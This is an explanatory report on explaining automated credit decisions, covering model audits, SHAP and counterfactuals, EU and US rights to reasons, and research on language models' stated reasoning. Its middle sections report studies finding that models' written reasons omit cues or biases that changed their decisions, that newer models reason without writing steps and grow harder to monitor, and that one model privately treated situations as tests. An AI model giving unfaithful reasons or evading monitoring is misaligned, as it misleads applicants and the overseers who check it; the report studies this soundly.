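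Models that lenders train on real data may be much easier to audit than the worst member of their class. *XAudit* found that audits took far fewer queries on average than in the worst case. Its auditor tested whether a decision tree used a particular feature, such as sex, and was shown the path of questions that led to each decision. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes (the tree's questions and end points). For a 1,030-node tree trained on credit-card defaults, the auditor needed 54 queries on average, against 905 for random testing without explanations. Anchors, which don't help in the worst case, more than halved the queries needed to reconstruct a linear model of people's incomes.

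These averages are encouraging, but the auditor knew the type of model and could trust the answers. The path through a tree is also part of the model's actual logic, so the result for trees is better evidence for tracing than for post-hoc explanation.

There is also evidence that ordinary models can behave erratically. Günther and colleagues show a random forest whose prediction reverses again a very short distance from a counterfactual. Another of their examples shows that the shares from a common version of SHAP become uninformative, even for simple step functions, when two features always agree, as J and A did in the extreme case of the old loans. This version uses the model's scores for combinations that never occur, such as a new job with an old account, and models can differ in those scores while treating every real applicant identically.

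Explanations can still help developers find faults. When LIME highlighted the word "Posting" in a classifier of online posts, the developers could confirm the problem in the training data. If the hint had been wrong, they would have lost a few minutes. A refused applicant can't make that check and may spend two years acting on a wrong hint. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, similarly find that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors have limited value for contesting a decision. Providers can also shape explanations to suit their own interests, although the theorems apply equally to a lender that explains its decisions as honestly as it can.

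The most practical remedy is to add a fact about the model to the explanation. Suppose a counterfactual earns 130 points, 30 above the approval mark, and the lender guarantees that €1,000 of income never changes the score by more than 3 points. The applicant then knows that the counterfactual would still be approved with an income nearly €10,000 lower. Another useful fact would be a fixed direction of effect for each feature, as in the credit model that Chen and colleagues built. If the lender guaranteed that a steady job, low debts and an old account never lower a score, Model 2 would be impossible. The same shares of −20, +15 and +10 would then imply that two years in the job would bring the applicant to at least 112 points, so the advice in the letter would be sound.

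The lender has to build the guarantee into the model and also tell the applicant about it. Model 1 is as simple as a model can be, but an applicant who receives only its three shares can't distinguish it from Model 2.

Günther and colleagues conjecture more broadly that a model allows useful explanations of this kind for everyone only if it is already simple. This strengthens the case for legible models, because a tree limited to depth 3 has at most eight end points, and a lender could print the whole tree in the letter. Explanations are more useful for models that are too long to print but provably stable, such as boosted trees with a guaranteed direction for each feature.

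## Explanations that language models write about themselves

Attributions, surrogates and counterfactuals describe a model from outside. A language model can also write its own explanation, in prose an applicant can read at once. Suppose the lender replaces Model 1 with the language model, which reads the whole file, recommends a decision and gives a reason. For the refused applicant it might write, "Refuse, because the applicant has been in the current job for less than two years."

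The lender's letter gave almost the same reason. When Model 1 made the decision, anyone with its formula could check the letter against it. Now the same network produces both the decision and the reason, and there is no formula to check the reason against.

### Reasons before and after the answer

Each token that a language model writes depends on all the text before it. Whether a stated reason can influence the decision therefore depends on which of them comes first. If the vertical bar means "given", the model picks its words from these probabilities:

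Answer first: P(reason | file, answer)

Reasoning first: P(answer | file, reasoning)

If the network writes "Refuse" before its reason, the reason can't have produced the refusal. The network computes what text is likely to follow the file and the refusal. If the lender's software replaced "Refuse" with "Approve", the network would probably write equally fluent reasons for approval. The reason may still be correct, because the network can draw on intermediate results from the earlier calculation. But ordinary training favours reasons that readers find convincing, and rarely involves checking them against those results.

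Reasoning written before the answer, known as a chain of thought, can influence the answer, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write a long one. But the file also appears in the second formula, so a detail in the file can affect the answer directly without appearing in the reasoning. The detail can also change the reasoning without appearing in it, for example by making it harsher about the same debts.

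*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it. These changes affected the models' answers substantially more on some tasks than on others.

### Adding a cue that changes the answer

Researchers usually test stated reasoning in four steps:

1. They put a multiple-choice question to the model and record the answer.
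2. They ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the one in the cue.
4. They check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue) / (all answers that changed to match the cue)

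Since the cue is the only change to the input, it probably caused the change in the answer. Reasoning that doesn't acknowledge the cue leaves out part of the reason the answer changed.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, before today's reasoning models. Some of their cues were suggested answers, and others were patterns in the position of the correct option. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning gave other grounds for them.

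*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, repeated the test on two reasoning models, using six types of cue on questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge. As Young reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When further training led a model to exploit such cues more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

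Young then tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available parameters, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rates for single models ran from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear link to size. The type of cue also mattered:

| Cue | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
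| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its score in Anthropic's test. Young suggests possible reasons: the cues were more explicit, the judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. A second method of judging the same 10,276 answers gave an overall rate of 82.6% and raised the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68.3% to 98.9%. Some answers may also have changed by chance, because Young ran each question only once with each cue. A lender therefore shouldn't treat a published rate as a fixed property of the model it buys.

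The chains of thought also mentioned the cue far more often than the final answers did, at about 87.5% compared with 28.6% in a rough keyword search. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, although short answers to multiple-choice questions may leave little room to mention the cue. An applicant would normally see only the final answer, so a lender that uses a reasoning model should keep the chain of thought in the decision record.

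### Tests on hiring and credit decisions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether details in applicants' files, such as names, hobbies and turns of phrase, affect language models' decisions without appearing in their reasoning. They had seven models act as recruiters, loan officers and university admissions officers. For the loan task, they used 2,500 artificial applications.

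Another language model read a few of the applications and proposed details that might matter, such as religion or a formal tone. The researchers then produced pairs of applications, one that emphasised the detail and one that removed or reversed it, and compared the decisions:

effect = (approved only with the detail − approved only without it) / number of pairs

Suppose 200 of 2,500 applications succeed only with the detail and 100 succeed only without it. The effect is 4 percentage points. If the detail made no difference and the model's decisions on close cases merely varied at random, the 300 changed decisions would split about evenly. A split as uneven as 200 to 100 would occur by chance less than once in ten million tries. Counting changes in both directions separates the influence of a detail from random variation, which the simple cue test doesn't do.

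In one pair of applications with the same finances, a sentence about religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Its reasoning for the refusal treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while its reasoning for the approval treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across all 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

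Three of the seven models favoured loan applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two of those also favoured a formal tone. These effects alone don't show that a model discriminates unlawfully, and the altered applications may have differed in more than the intended detail. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed details but may have missed some flawed pairs of applications. The effects are also small, so most decisions didn't depend on the detail, but an applicant can't tell from the model's reasoning whether theirs did.

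The test also counts a detail as stated even if the model's reasoning dismisses it. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, but in loan files it could call them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A model could write that about a detail that changed its decision and still pass the test.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran a similar test with real résumés, changing the names to signal race and gender. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, despite instructions not to discriminate. For 63 résumés, the decision changed when the name changed, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

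Karvonen and Marks suggest that how well a model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning depends on the type of task. A model may need written steps to solve a difficult mathematics problem, so those steps have to contain much of the reasoning that produces the answer. It can screen a résumé without written steps and easily write a plausible case for either decision. Most credit files probably resemble résumés in this respect.

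Reasoning can also be unfaithful without any planted cue or altered detail. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions, such as when a model answers yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

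### Reasoning that is not written down

Newer models need written steps for fewer problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, estimates how long a strong student would need to solve the hardest mathematics problems that a model can solve without written working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports an estimate of about 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with at most six minutes for the models AISI had tested before.

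AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as part of a wider trend that makes it harder to catch a system's mistakes or misconduct by watching it. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the changes came faster than the institute had expected. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI on "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning. Google DeepMind also found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remained legible and informative.

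*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the change at OpenAI to general progress. Models that predict text better before any further training can also solve more problems without written steps, and some changes in network design have the same effect. The researchers expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. Training doesn't reward legibility, nor does it reward written steps for their own sake.

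In the specimen decision record, officer 31 spent seven minutes on the applicant's file. A model that can do competition mathematics that would take a person 40 minutes, all without writing anything down, can probably decide on a loan the same way, though times for the two tasks aren't directly comparable. If it writes out reasoning anyway, the lender has less reason to assume that the decision depended on that reasoning.

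One remedy is to compute the answer from the written steps. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into computer code, and running the code produces the answer. The code is necessarily a faithful account of how the answer was computed, though the model could still have translated the question wrongly. The lender's original system works much the same way, since the language model only supplies a date and Model 1 does the calculation. Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions, such as whether an applicant's business plan is sound.

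### Reading the network directly

Researchers who don't want to depend on what a model writes can study its activations, the intermediate results it computes for each token. An activation is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. A single number seldom stands for one concept, because the model uses overlapping sets of numbers to represent different concepts, which is called superposition.

Decomposition tries to separate the concepts. A second network learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

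activation ≈ a₁ × pattern₁ + a₂ × pattern₂ + …

Most of the weights a₁, a₂ and so on are zero for any given token, so only a few patterns are active. Researchers label a pattern by looking at the texts that activate it, and then study how patterns in one layer of the network influence those in the next.

The steps a language model describes can differ from the steps it took, even in simple sums. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

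A newer approach translates activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models. One turns an activation h into a short description, and the other sees only the description and tries to recover h. Training adjusts both to reduce the distance between the original and the recovered version:

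minimise: distance between h and reconstruct(describe(h))

If the second model recovers h well, the description must contain a good deal of information about h. But the formula does not reward true or readable sentences, so a description can include false claims. The describing model also starts as a copy of the model under study, so a language model is again writing the explanation. Unlike a model's ordinary account of its own reasons, however, each description comes with a measure of how much of h it preserves.

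Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test of its behaviour, although its output did not mention this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. The descriptions could also reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context contained clues. A network could therefore represent a credit applicant's gender even if the credit file never states it.

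A network can represent a trait without using it, so researchers also edit activations to see whether the decisions change. In a toy example, each activation has only two numbers, which average (6, 3) for text about men and (2, 3) for text about women. The averages differ only in the first number, so the edit sets that number to the midpoint, 4, in every activation. Both (5, 7) and (1, 7) become (4, 7). The second number, which might hold information about work experience, stays the same.

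Karvonen and Marks made edits of this kind for race and gender in four models with public parameters. The edits reduced gaps in interview rates from as much as 11 percentage points to typically less than 1 point, and always less than 2.5. This is good evidence that information about race and gender inside those networks helped cause the gaps. But Karvonen and Marks had found the silent reasoning in commercial models, whose activations outsiders can't edit, so they didn't show the silent reasoning and the internal cause of the gaps in the same model. The edit also lowered one model's score on a test of general knowledge from 73.2% to 69.5%.

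Companies that build these tools have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering networks to solving specific problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding a network by decomposing it. A complete account of a network has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is working better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools on its live systems, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

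Other partial tools are at an earlier stage. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a "lens" that lists the concepts a network represents at its middle layers, though the update describes such results as preliminary. A lender with access to the model's activations could use tools like these to look for a factor that the stated reasoning left out, but not to certify that a decision had no hidden factor.

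### People also reconstruct their reasons

A defender of language models can reply that human explanations have the same weakness. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and almost all denied that position could have mattered. Turpin and colleagues ran a similar test on language models and got much the same result.

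Karvonen and Marks took their design from field experiments in which economists sent employers matching résumés with different names. Economists need such experiments because employers' stated reasons, too, are a poor guide to discrimination. This gives some support to Esposito's complaint about a double standard.

A reason can justify a decision that it didn't cause. If a lending manual requires two years in the current job and an applicant has less, the rule justifies a refusal, whatever led the loan officer or the model to it. The applicant can check the rule and their start date. The cause matters much more where the manual leaves room for judgement, because an unstated preference can then decide the case.

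Giving a reason can affect a loan officer's later decisions more than a language model's. If an officer refuses one applicant for having too little time in their job, then approves another who has been in theirs for three months, a colleague can ask why. Officers who expect that question may decide more consistently. A language model usually handles each application separately, so the reason it wrote for one applicant doesn't affect the next decision unless the lender includes earlier decisions in the prompt.

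Twenty loan officers are likely to have different unstated preferences, which may partly offset one another, whereas a single model version that handles every file applies the same preference each time.

A model is easier to test than a person. If a model's explanation for refusing a loan cites the applicant's short time in their job, the lender can check this by changing the start date in the employer's letter and running the file again, several hundred times if the answers vary. A human loan officer would remember the file, which could affect their second decision.

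## What affected people are told and what they can do with it

Unlike the lender, a refused applicant can't test the model and depends on what the lender chooses to disclose or must disclose. The leading European Union judgment on that obligation arose from a €10-a-month phone contract.

### The refused phone contract

CK (the court papers give only initials) wanted to take out or extend a contract with an Austrian mobile operator. The operator refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating firm, had automatically assessed her creditworthiness as too low. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority. It ordered the firm to give her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

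Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight in it. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It lost in October 2019, and the ruling became final. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough, although CK had received nothing new. CK then went to court herself.

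The Administrative Court in Vienna saw clear signs that the firm's information was wrong. It suggested that CK's credit standing was very good, while the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who thought that the firm owed CK at least four things:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
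- the value she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert added that the firm should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the firm's account of her own score against other cases.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, whether the GDPR requires this much. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The GDPR lets people contest a fully automated decision and give their point of view, and the Court reasoned that they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The explanation therefore has to be concise and easy to understand, and it must show people which of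 their data the firm used.

A firm can't meet this standard by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail. It also can't refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated to explain. The judgment doesn't forbid sending a formula as well, and a lender could easily include one as short as Model 1's beneath a plain explanation.

The Court also said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court mentioned it as one possibility and did not prescribe a method.

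The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. If Dun & Bradstreet had told CK one result and used another, it had to explain the difference. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation, but the Court of Justice did not expressly grant her that. It said she could check her personal data under a separate part of Article 15, and it did not require the list of other people's scores.

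Trade secrets can limit what the person receives, but the firm doesn't get to decide that itself. It has to hand the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. The same applies to other people's personal data. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow this. A judge may therefore see the full trace while the affected person gets only an explanation. Giving a judge access helps when information is secret, but much less when it is complex, since the Vienna court needed an expert even to work out what to ask for.

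CK's case went back to the national court in Vienna after the judgment. That court has to decide the dispute itself, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

### When a score counts as the decision

Dun & Bradstreet rated CK, and the phone company turned her away. When two firms divide the work like this, each can say the other should explain the decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made this argument against a woman known as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

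In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the firm that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases where the consumer's score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain, and the bank would have a duty it couldn't fulfil, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

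The ruling also affects whether an agency may calculate such scores. The GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions with significant effects unless they are necessary for a contract, national or EU law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must have safeguards, such as the right to contest the decision.

It's less clear how the ruling applies to the loan example, where the lender runs Model 1 itself and officer 31 confirms the refusal. If the officer reconsidered the case during those seven minutes, the decision was not fully automated, and Article 15(1)(h) may not apply. If officers confirm nearly every refusal without thinking, one could argue by analogy with SCHUFA that the score was the decision. The Court did not settle that question in either judgment, since both cases involved a separate scoring firm.

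### Other rights to an explanation

Several other laws give people a right to reasons, and some apply even if a person makes the final decision.

| Rule | When it applies | What the person can get | Trace or explanation? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Fully automated decision with significant effects | The procedure and principles applied to their data | Explanation | In force |
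| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit check that involves automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | Explanation | Applies since 20 November 2026, through national law |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, with significant adverse effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Explanation | Disputed for credit; safest to assume December 2027 |
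| US Regulation B | Refusal of credit | The specific principal reasons | Explanation | In force |
| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | Adverse decision in areas such as credit and jobs, with AI as a substantial factor | The principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the types and sources of data | Explanation and part of a trace | Amended since; due in January 2027 |

The Consumer Credit Directive covers any credit check that involves automated processing, which closes the gap that officer 31 might open. It also lets consumers give their point of view and ask the lender to review the decision.

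Article 86 of the AI Act likewise covers decisions in which a person has the last word. It should matter most to job applicants, who have no equivalent of the Consumer Credit Directive. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit at all, because it excludes cases where other EU law already provides the same right. But Article 86 applies "only to the extent that" other EU law doesn't provide the right, so it could still fill gaps. Mortgages, for instance, fall outside the Consumer Credit Directive, and a mortgage decision that isn't fully automated also falls outside Article 15(1)(h).

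It is also unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that the provisions lawmakers did not postpone have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 86 may be one of these, because it is not in the chapter on high-risk systems. However, it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says the rules for such systems begin to apply on 2 December 2027. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before then would risk losing because of the start date alone.

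None of these rules gives the affected person a full trace. According to *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026; XAI is short for explainable AI), the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to document the system's design, logic and parameters, and to give the organisation that uses it instructions for interpreting its output. Only the last and simplest layer, the explanation under Article 86, is meant for the person affected.

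In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. As Shanklin and colleagues explain, a lender that refuses credit must state its "principal reasons", and both the regulation and the Act's purposes require those reasons to reflect the real basis of the decision. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issues the regulation, withdrew its guidance that complex algorithms were no excuse for vague reasons, but the duty comes from the regulation, which still applies. The Bureau's 2026 rule grew out of a proposal that covered other matters, such as whether a policy that unintentionally disadvantages a group counts as discrimination, and did not address the duty to give reasons.

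### Two letters to the same applicant

Under the European standard, the refused loan applicant could receive a letter like this:

> We refused your loan application on 5 June 2026. A computer program gave you 90 points, and we lend at 100 or more. The program used three facts. You started your current job on 3 June 2024, less than two years before you applied on 20 May 2026. Your debts of €6,000 are below 30% of your yearly income of €30,000. You have had your bank account since 14 April 2015. We refused the loan because of your time in your job. If you had been there for two years when you applied, you would have scored 130 points and we would have approved the loan. Lower debts would not have changed the result. You can tell us if any of these facts is wrong, ask a member of staff to review the decision, and tell us why you disagree with it.

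The letter goes somewhat beyond the legal minimum. The lender decided before 20 November 2026, when the Consumer Credit Directive did not yet apply, so the applicant would have had to rely on the GDPR to demand such a letter. For an application made today, the right to an explanation and a review would not depend on how carefully officer 31 had read the file.

A US lender could write much less:

> We cannot approve your application for credit. The principal reason for our decision is your length of employment. Federal law prohibits lenders from discriminating against applicants on grounds such as race, religion, sex or age. The name and address of the agency that supervises us are below.

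A US notice denying credit includes a longer statement on discrimination, but the reason for the denial can be short. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant, but does not let the lender say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

Both letters are accurate, but only the European one shows the applicant that the cutoff is two years and that they had passed it two days before the refusal. That applicant could reapply on the day the letter arrived and score 130. The recipient of the US letter might wait another year to be safe.

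The difference is greater still under Model 2, where a steady job alone would not have helped this applicant. The US letter would stay the same, but a truthful counterfactual in the European letter would have to combine two years in the job with either heavier debts or a newer bank account, and few lenders would want to sign such a letter. A duty to supply counterfactuals can therefore expose faults in a model that a list of reasons would hide, although with a large model the lender may find a less embarrassing counterfactual to send.

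### What lay readers gain from explanations

Experiments suggest that explanations can help people predict what a model will do, but that this doesn't reliably help them notice when it's wrong.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some people saw how the model worked and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following its advice when that would have helped them. Seeing the model's workings also made people worse at catching its large mistakes on unusual apartments, which the researchers suspected was due to information overload.

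In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal compared five explanation methods by asking students to predict a model's output before and after seeing explanations. Few of the methods clearly helped, though LIME raised the students' accuracy by about 11 percentage points on tables of data. The students had taken courses in computing or statistics, so ordinary loan applicants might gain less. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped, so a lender can't find out whether its explanation letters work by asking customers if they like them.

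An explanation can satisfy people even if it's empty. In a well-known 1978 study, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues tried to jump the queue for a photocopier, with 120 people in all:

| Reason given | Agreed to let someone copy 5 pages first | Agreed to let someone copy 20 pages first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

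The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour but did not help with a larger one. Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea on a program that recommends food, in a 2019 laboratory study with 30 people in three groups. Empty explanations produced a similar level of trust to real ones, but the study was too small to show that the two kinds are equivalent. A refused loan is also more like the larger favour, so applicants may read a refusal letter more critically than either study's main result implies.

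In 2023, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues studied a case closer to the loan example, using an imagined loan decision with 267 people. Explanations made people more likely to feel properly informed. Being able to contest the decision made them more likely to consider the procedure fair, while human oversight had no detectable effect. The experiment measured judgements about fairness and did not test whether an explanation helps someone overturn a wrong decision.

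### Do explanation methods meet the legal standard?

Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya, Marco Huber and colleagues examined several areas of European and German law in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024). They concluded that each area requires explanations with different properties and that current methods don't fully provide them. The main shortcomings are that the methods may misrepresent the model and don't show how certain their results are.

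Sovrano and colleagues rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties that the AI Act's explanation duties may call for. SHAP received 5 both for naming only features that matter and for not missing any, but 3 for covering the model's full rationale. DiCE, a program that searches for varied counterfactuals, received 5 for naming only features that matter but 1 for stability, which measures whether similar applicants get similar explanations. The low stability score is awkward for lenders because counterfactuals are the form of explanation that the Court of Justice hinted at.

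These ratings are expert judgements. The researchers made them by revising first estimates from ChatGPT, and they acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove compliance. A top score for faithfulness doesn't guarantee sound advice either, as Model 2 showed.

The gap exists mainly for black boxes. With Model 1, the lender can write the European letter by reading the formula, without any explanation method. The Court's refusal to accept complexity as an excuse therefore favours legible models, though it doesn't require them. A lender with a black box has to rely on methods that experts consider inadequate for the purpose, and bears the legal risk if they fail.

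### Explanation and justification

Górski objects that even a correct technical explanation may not give people what they are owed. A 55-year-old might learn that age contributed 40% towards a refusal, or that the bank would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. Both statements could accurately describe the model, but the applicant still wouldn't know whether the bank was entitled to count age against them.

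Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the "context of discovery", which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the "context of justification", which is what supports it. Explanation methods describe the first, but a court or a customer needs the second, in the form of reasons that refer to legal and social norms. Górski warns that without these reasons, firms can formally comply with transparency rules and still tell people nothing useful. The paper proposes a right that includes both a technical explanation and a legal justification, which is a milder conclusion than its title suggests, since the title sounds like a rejection of technical explanations.

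The Consumer Credit Directive already sets a standard for such a justification. It requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their finances, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. To justify Model 1's refusal, the lender would have to show why two years in a job is relevant to repayment and why it deserves more points than low debts. That could be difficult if the old loans supported the account-only scorecard just as well.

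But a lender can also justify a decision with grounds it didn't use, for example by citing the applicant's short time in the job when its model had relied on age. The requirement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* to explain the procedure "actually applied" forbids this, and someone with access to the decision record can prevent it in practice. Górski is right that people need both kinds of reason, but the justification is useful only if somebody can check that it states the actual grounds for the decision.

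### The evidence needed to contest a decision

Organisations that send decision letters usually assume that the decision was right and tell the applicant how to do better next time. Researchers call this recourse. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* argues that applicants who think the decision was wrong and want to contest it need a different kind of information.

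Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König, who wrote the paper, compare the decision a lender makes with the one it should make by its own standards:

actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

correct decision, given the applicant's features: approve if p(x) > τ

The applicant's true features are x, and the lender's record of them is x̃. The real chance that someone with given features will repay is p, the model's estimate of that chance is p̂, and the lowest chance the lender accepts is τ. The lender's decision can differ from the correct one because the file or the model is wrong. Even the correct decision can be unfair to an individual, because some people whose chance of repaying is below τ would have repaid.

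Freiesleben and colleagues find that explanations combined with common sense generally reveal, at most, that something is wrong, not whether it affected the applicant. In the counterfactual under Model 2, for example, heavier debts would have helped the applicant. Most people would expect the opposite, so the model has probably made a mistake somewhere near this applicant. But the mistake may be that it approves people with heavier debts, in which case refusing this applicant was correct.

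They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision on its own principles:

- **Incorrect data.** Suppose the employer's letter gave the start date as 3 June 2023 and the language model misread the year. With the right date, the applicant scores 130.
- **Conflicting models.** The account-only scorecard fitted the old loans as well as Model 1 did and would have given this applicant 130 points.
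- **Neglected evidence.** The applicant may have spent nine years with the same employer and changed posts in 2024. Model 1 doesn't consider earlier posts, but the lending manual has a rule about them.

A list of feature shares doesn't show incorrect data, neglected evidence or conflicts between models. An applicant can find incorrect data by checking the file, and may already have the neglected evidence. Conflicts between models are much harder for an applicant to use, because only the lender, or someone with its data, can train the alternatives. Such conflicts also probably shouldn't always lead to approval. Equally accurate models disagree most about people near the cutoff, so a lender that approved the applicant each time would in effect lower its cutoff. A conflict seems a better reason for a careful human review than for an automatic reversal.

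Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to these kinds of evidence. They appeal to the lender's own standards because they expect most disputes to be settled by negotiation rather than in court. This approach assumes that the lender is willing to apply its standards even when they count against it, and the researchers acknowledge that decision-makers often have little incentive to hand over evidence that people could use to challenge them.

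### Imperfect explanations and wrong data

But an explanation is arguably useful if it shows the applicant where to look for an error, whether or not it proves one. Even the brief US letter might prompt someone with three years in the job to ring the lender, and a clerk could then find the mistyped date.

The reply is strongest when a lender uses many features. If each file has 20 entries and each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of files contain at least one mistake. Few applicants would check all 20 entries, but most could check the three or four listed in a letter. Errors that hurt the applicant are also more likely than other errors to be listed there, because they will usually have lowered the score.

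Much of the benefit comes from seeing the data rather than from the explanation. An applicant who is told "you started on 3 June 2024" can see whether the date is right, whereas "length of employment" helps only someone who already suspects an error. The Court of Justice likewise treated the right to check one's data as separate from the right to an explanation. A lender can supply the recorded values whatever model it uses, and a more complex model doesn't make them less accurate.

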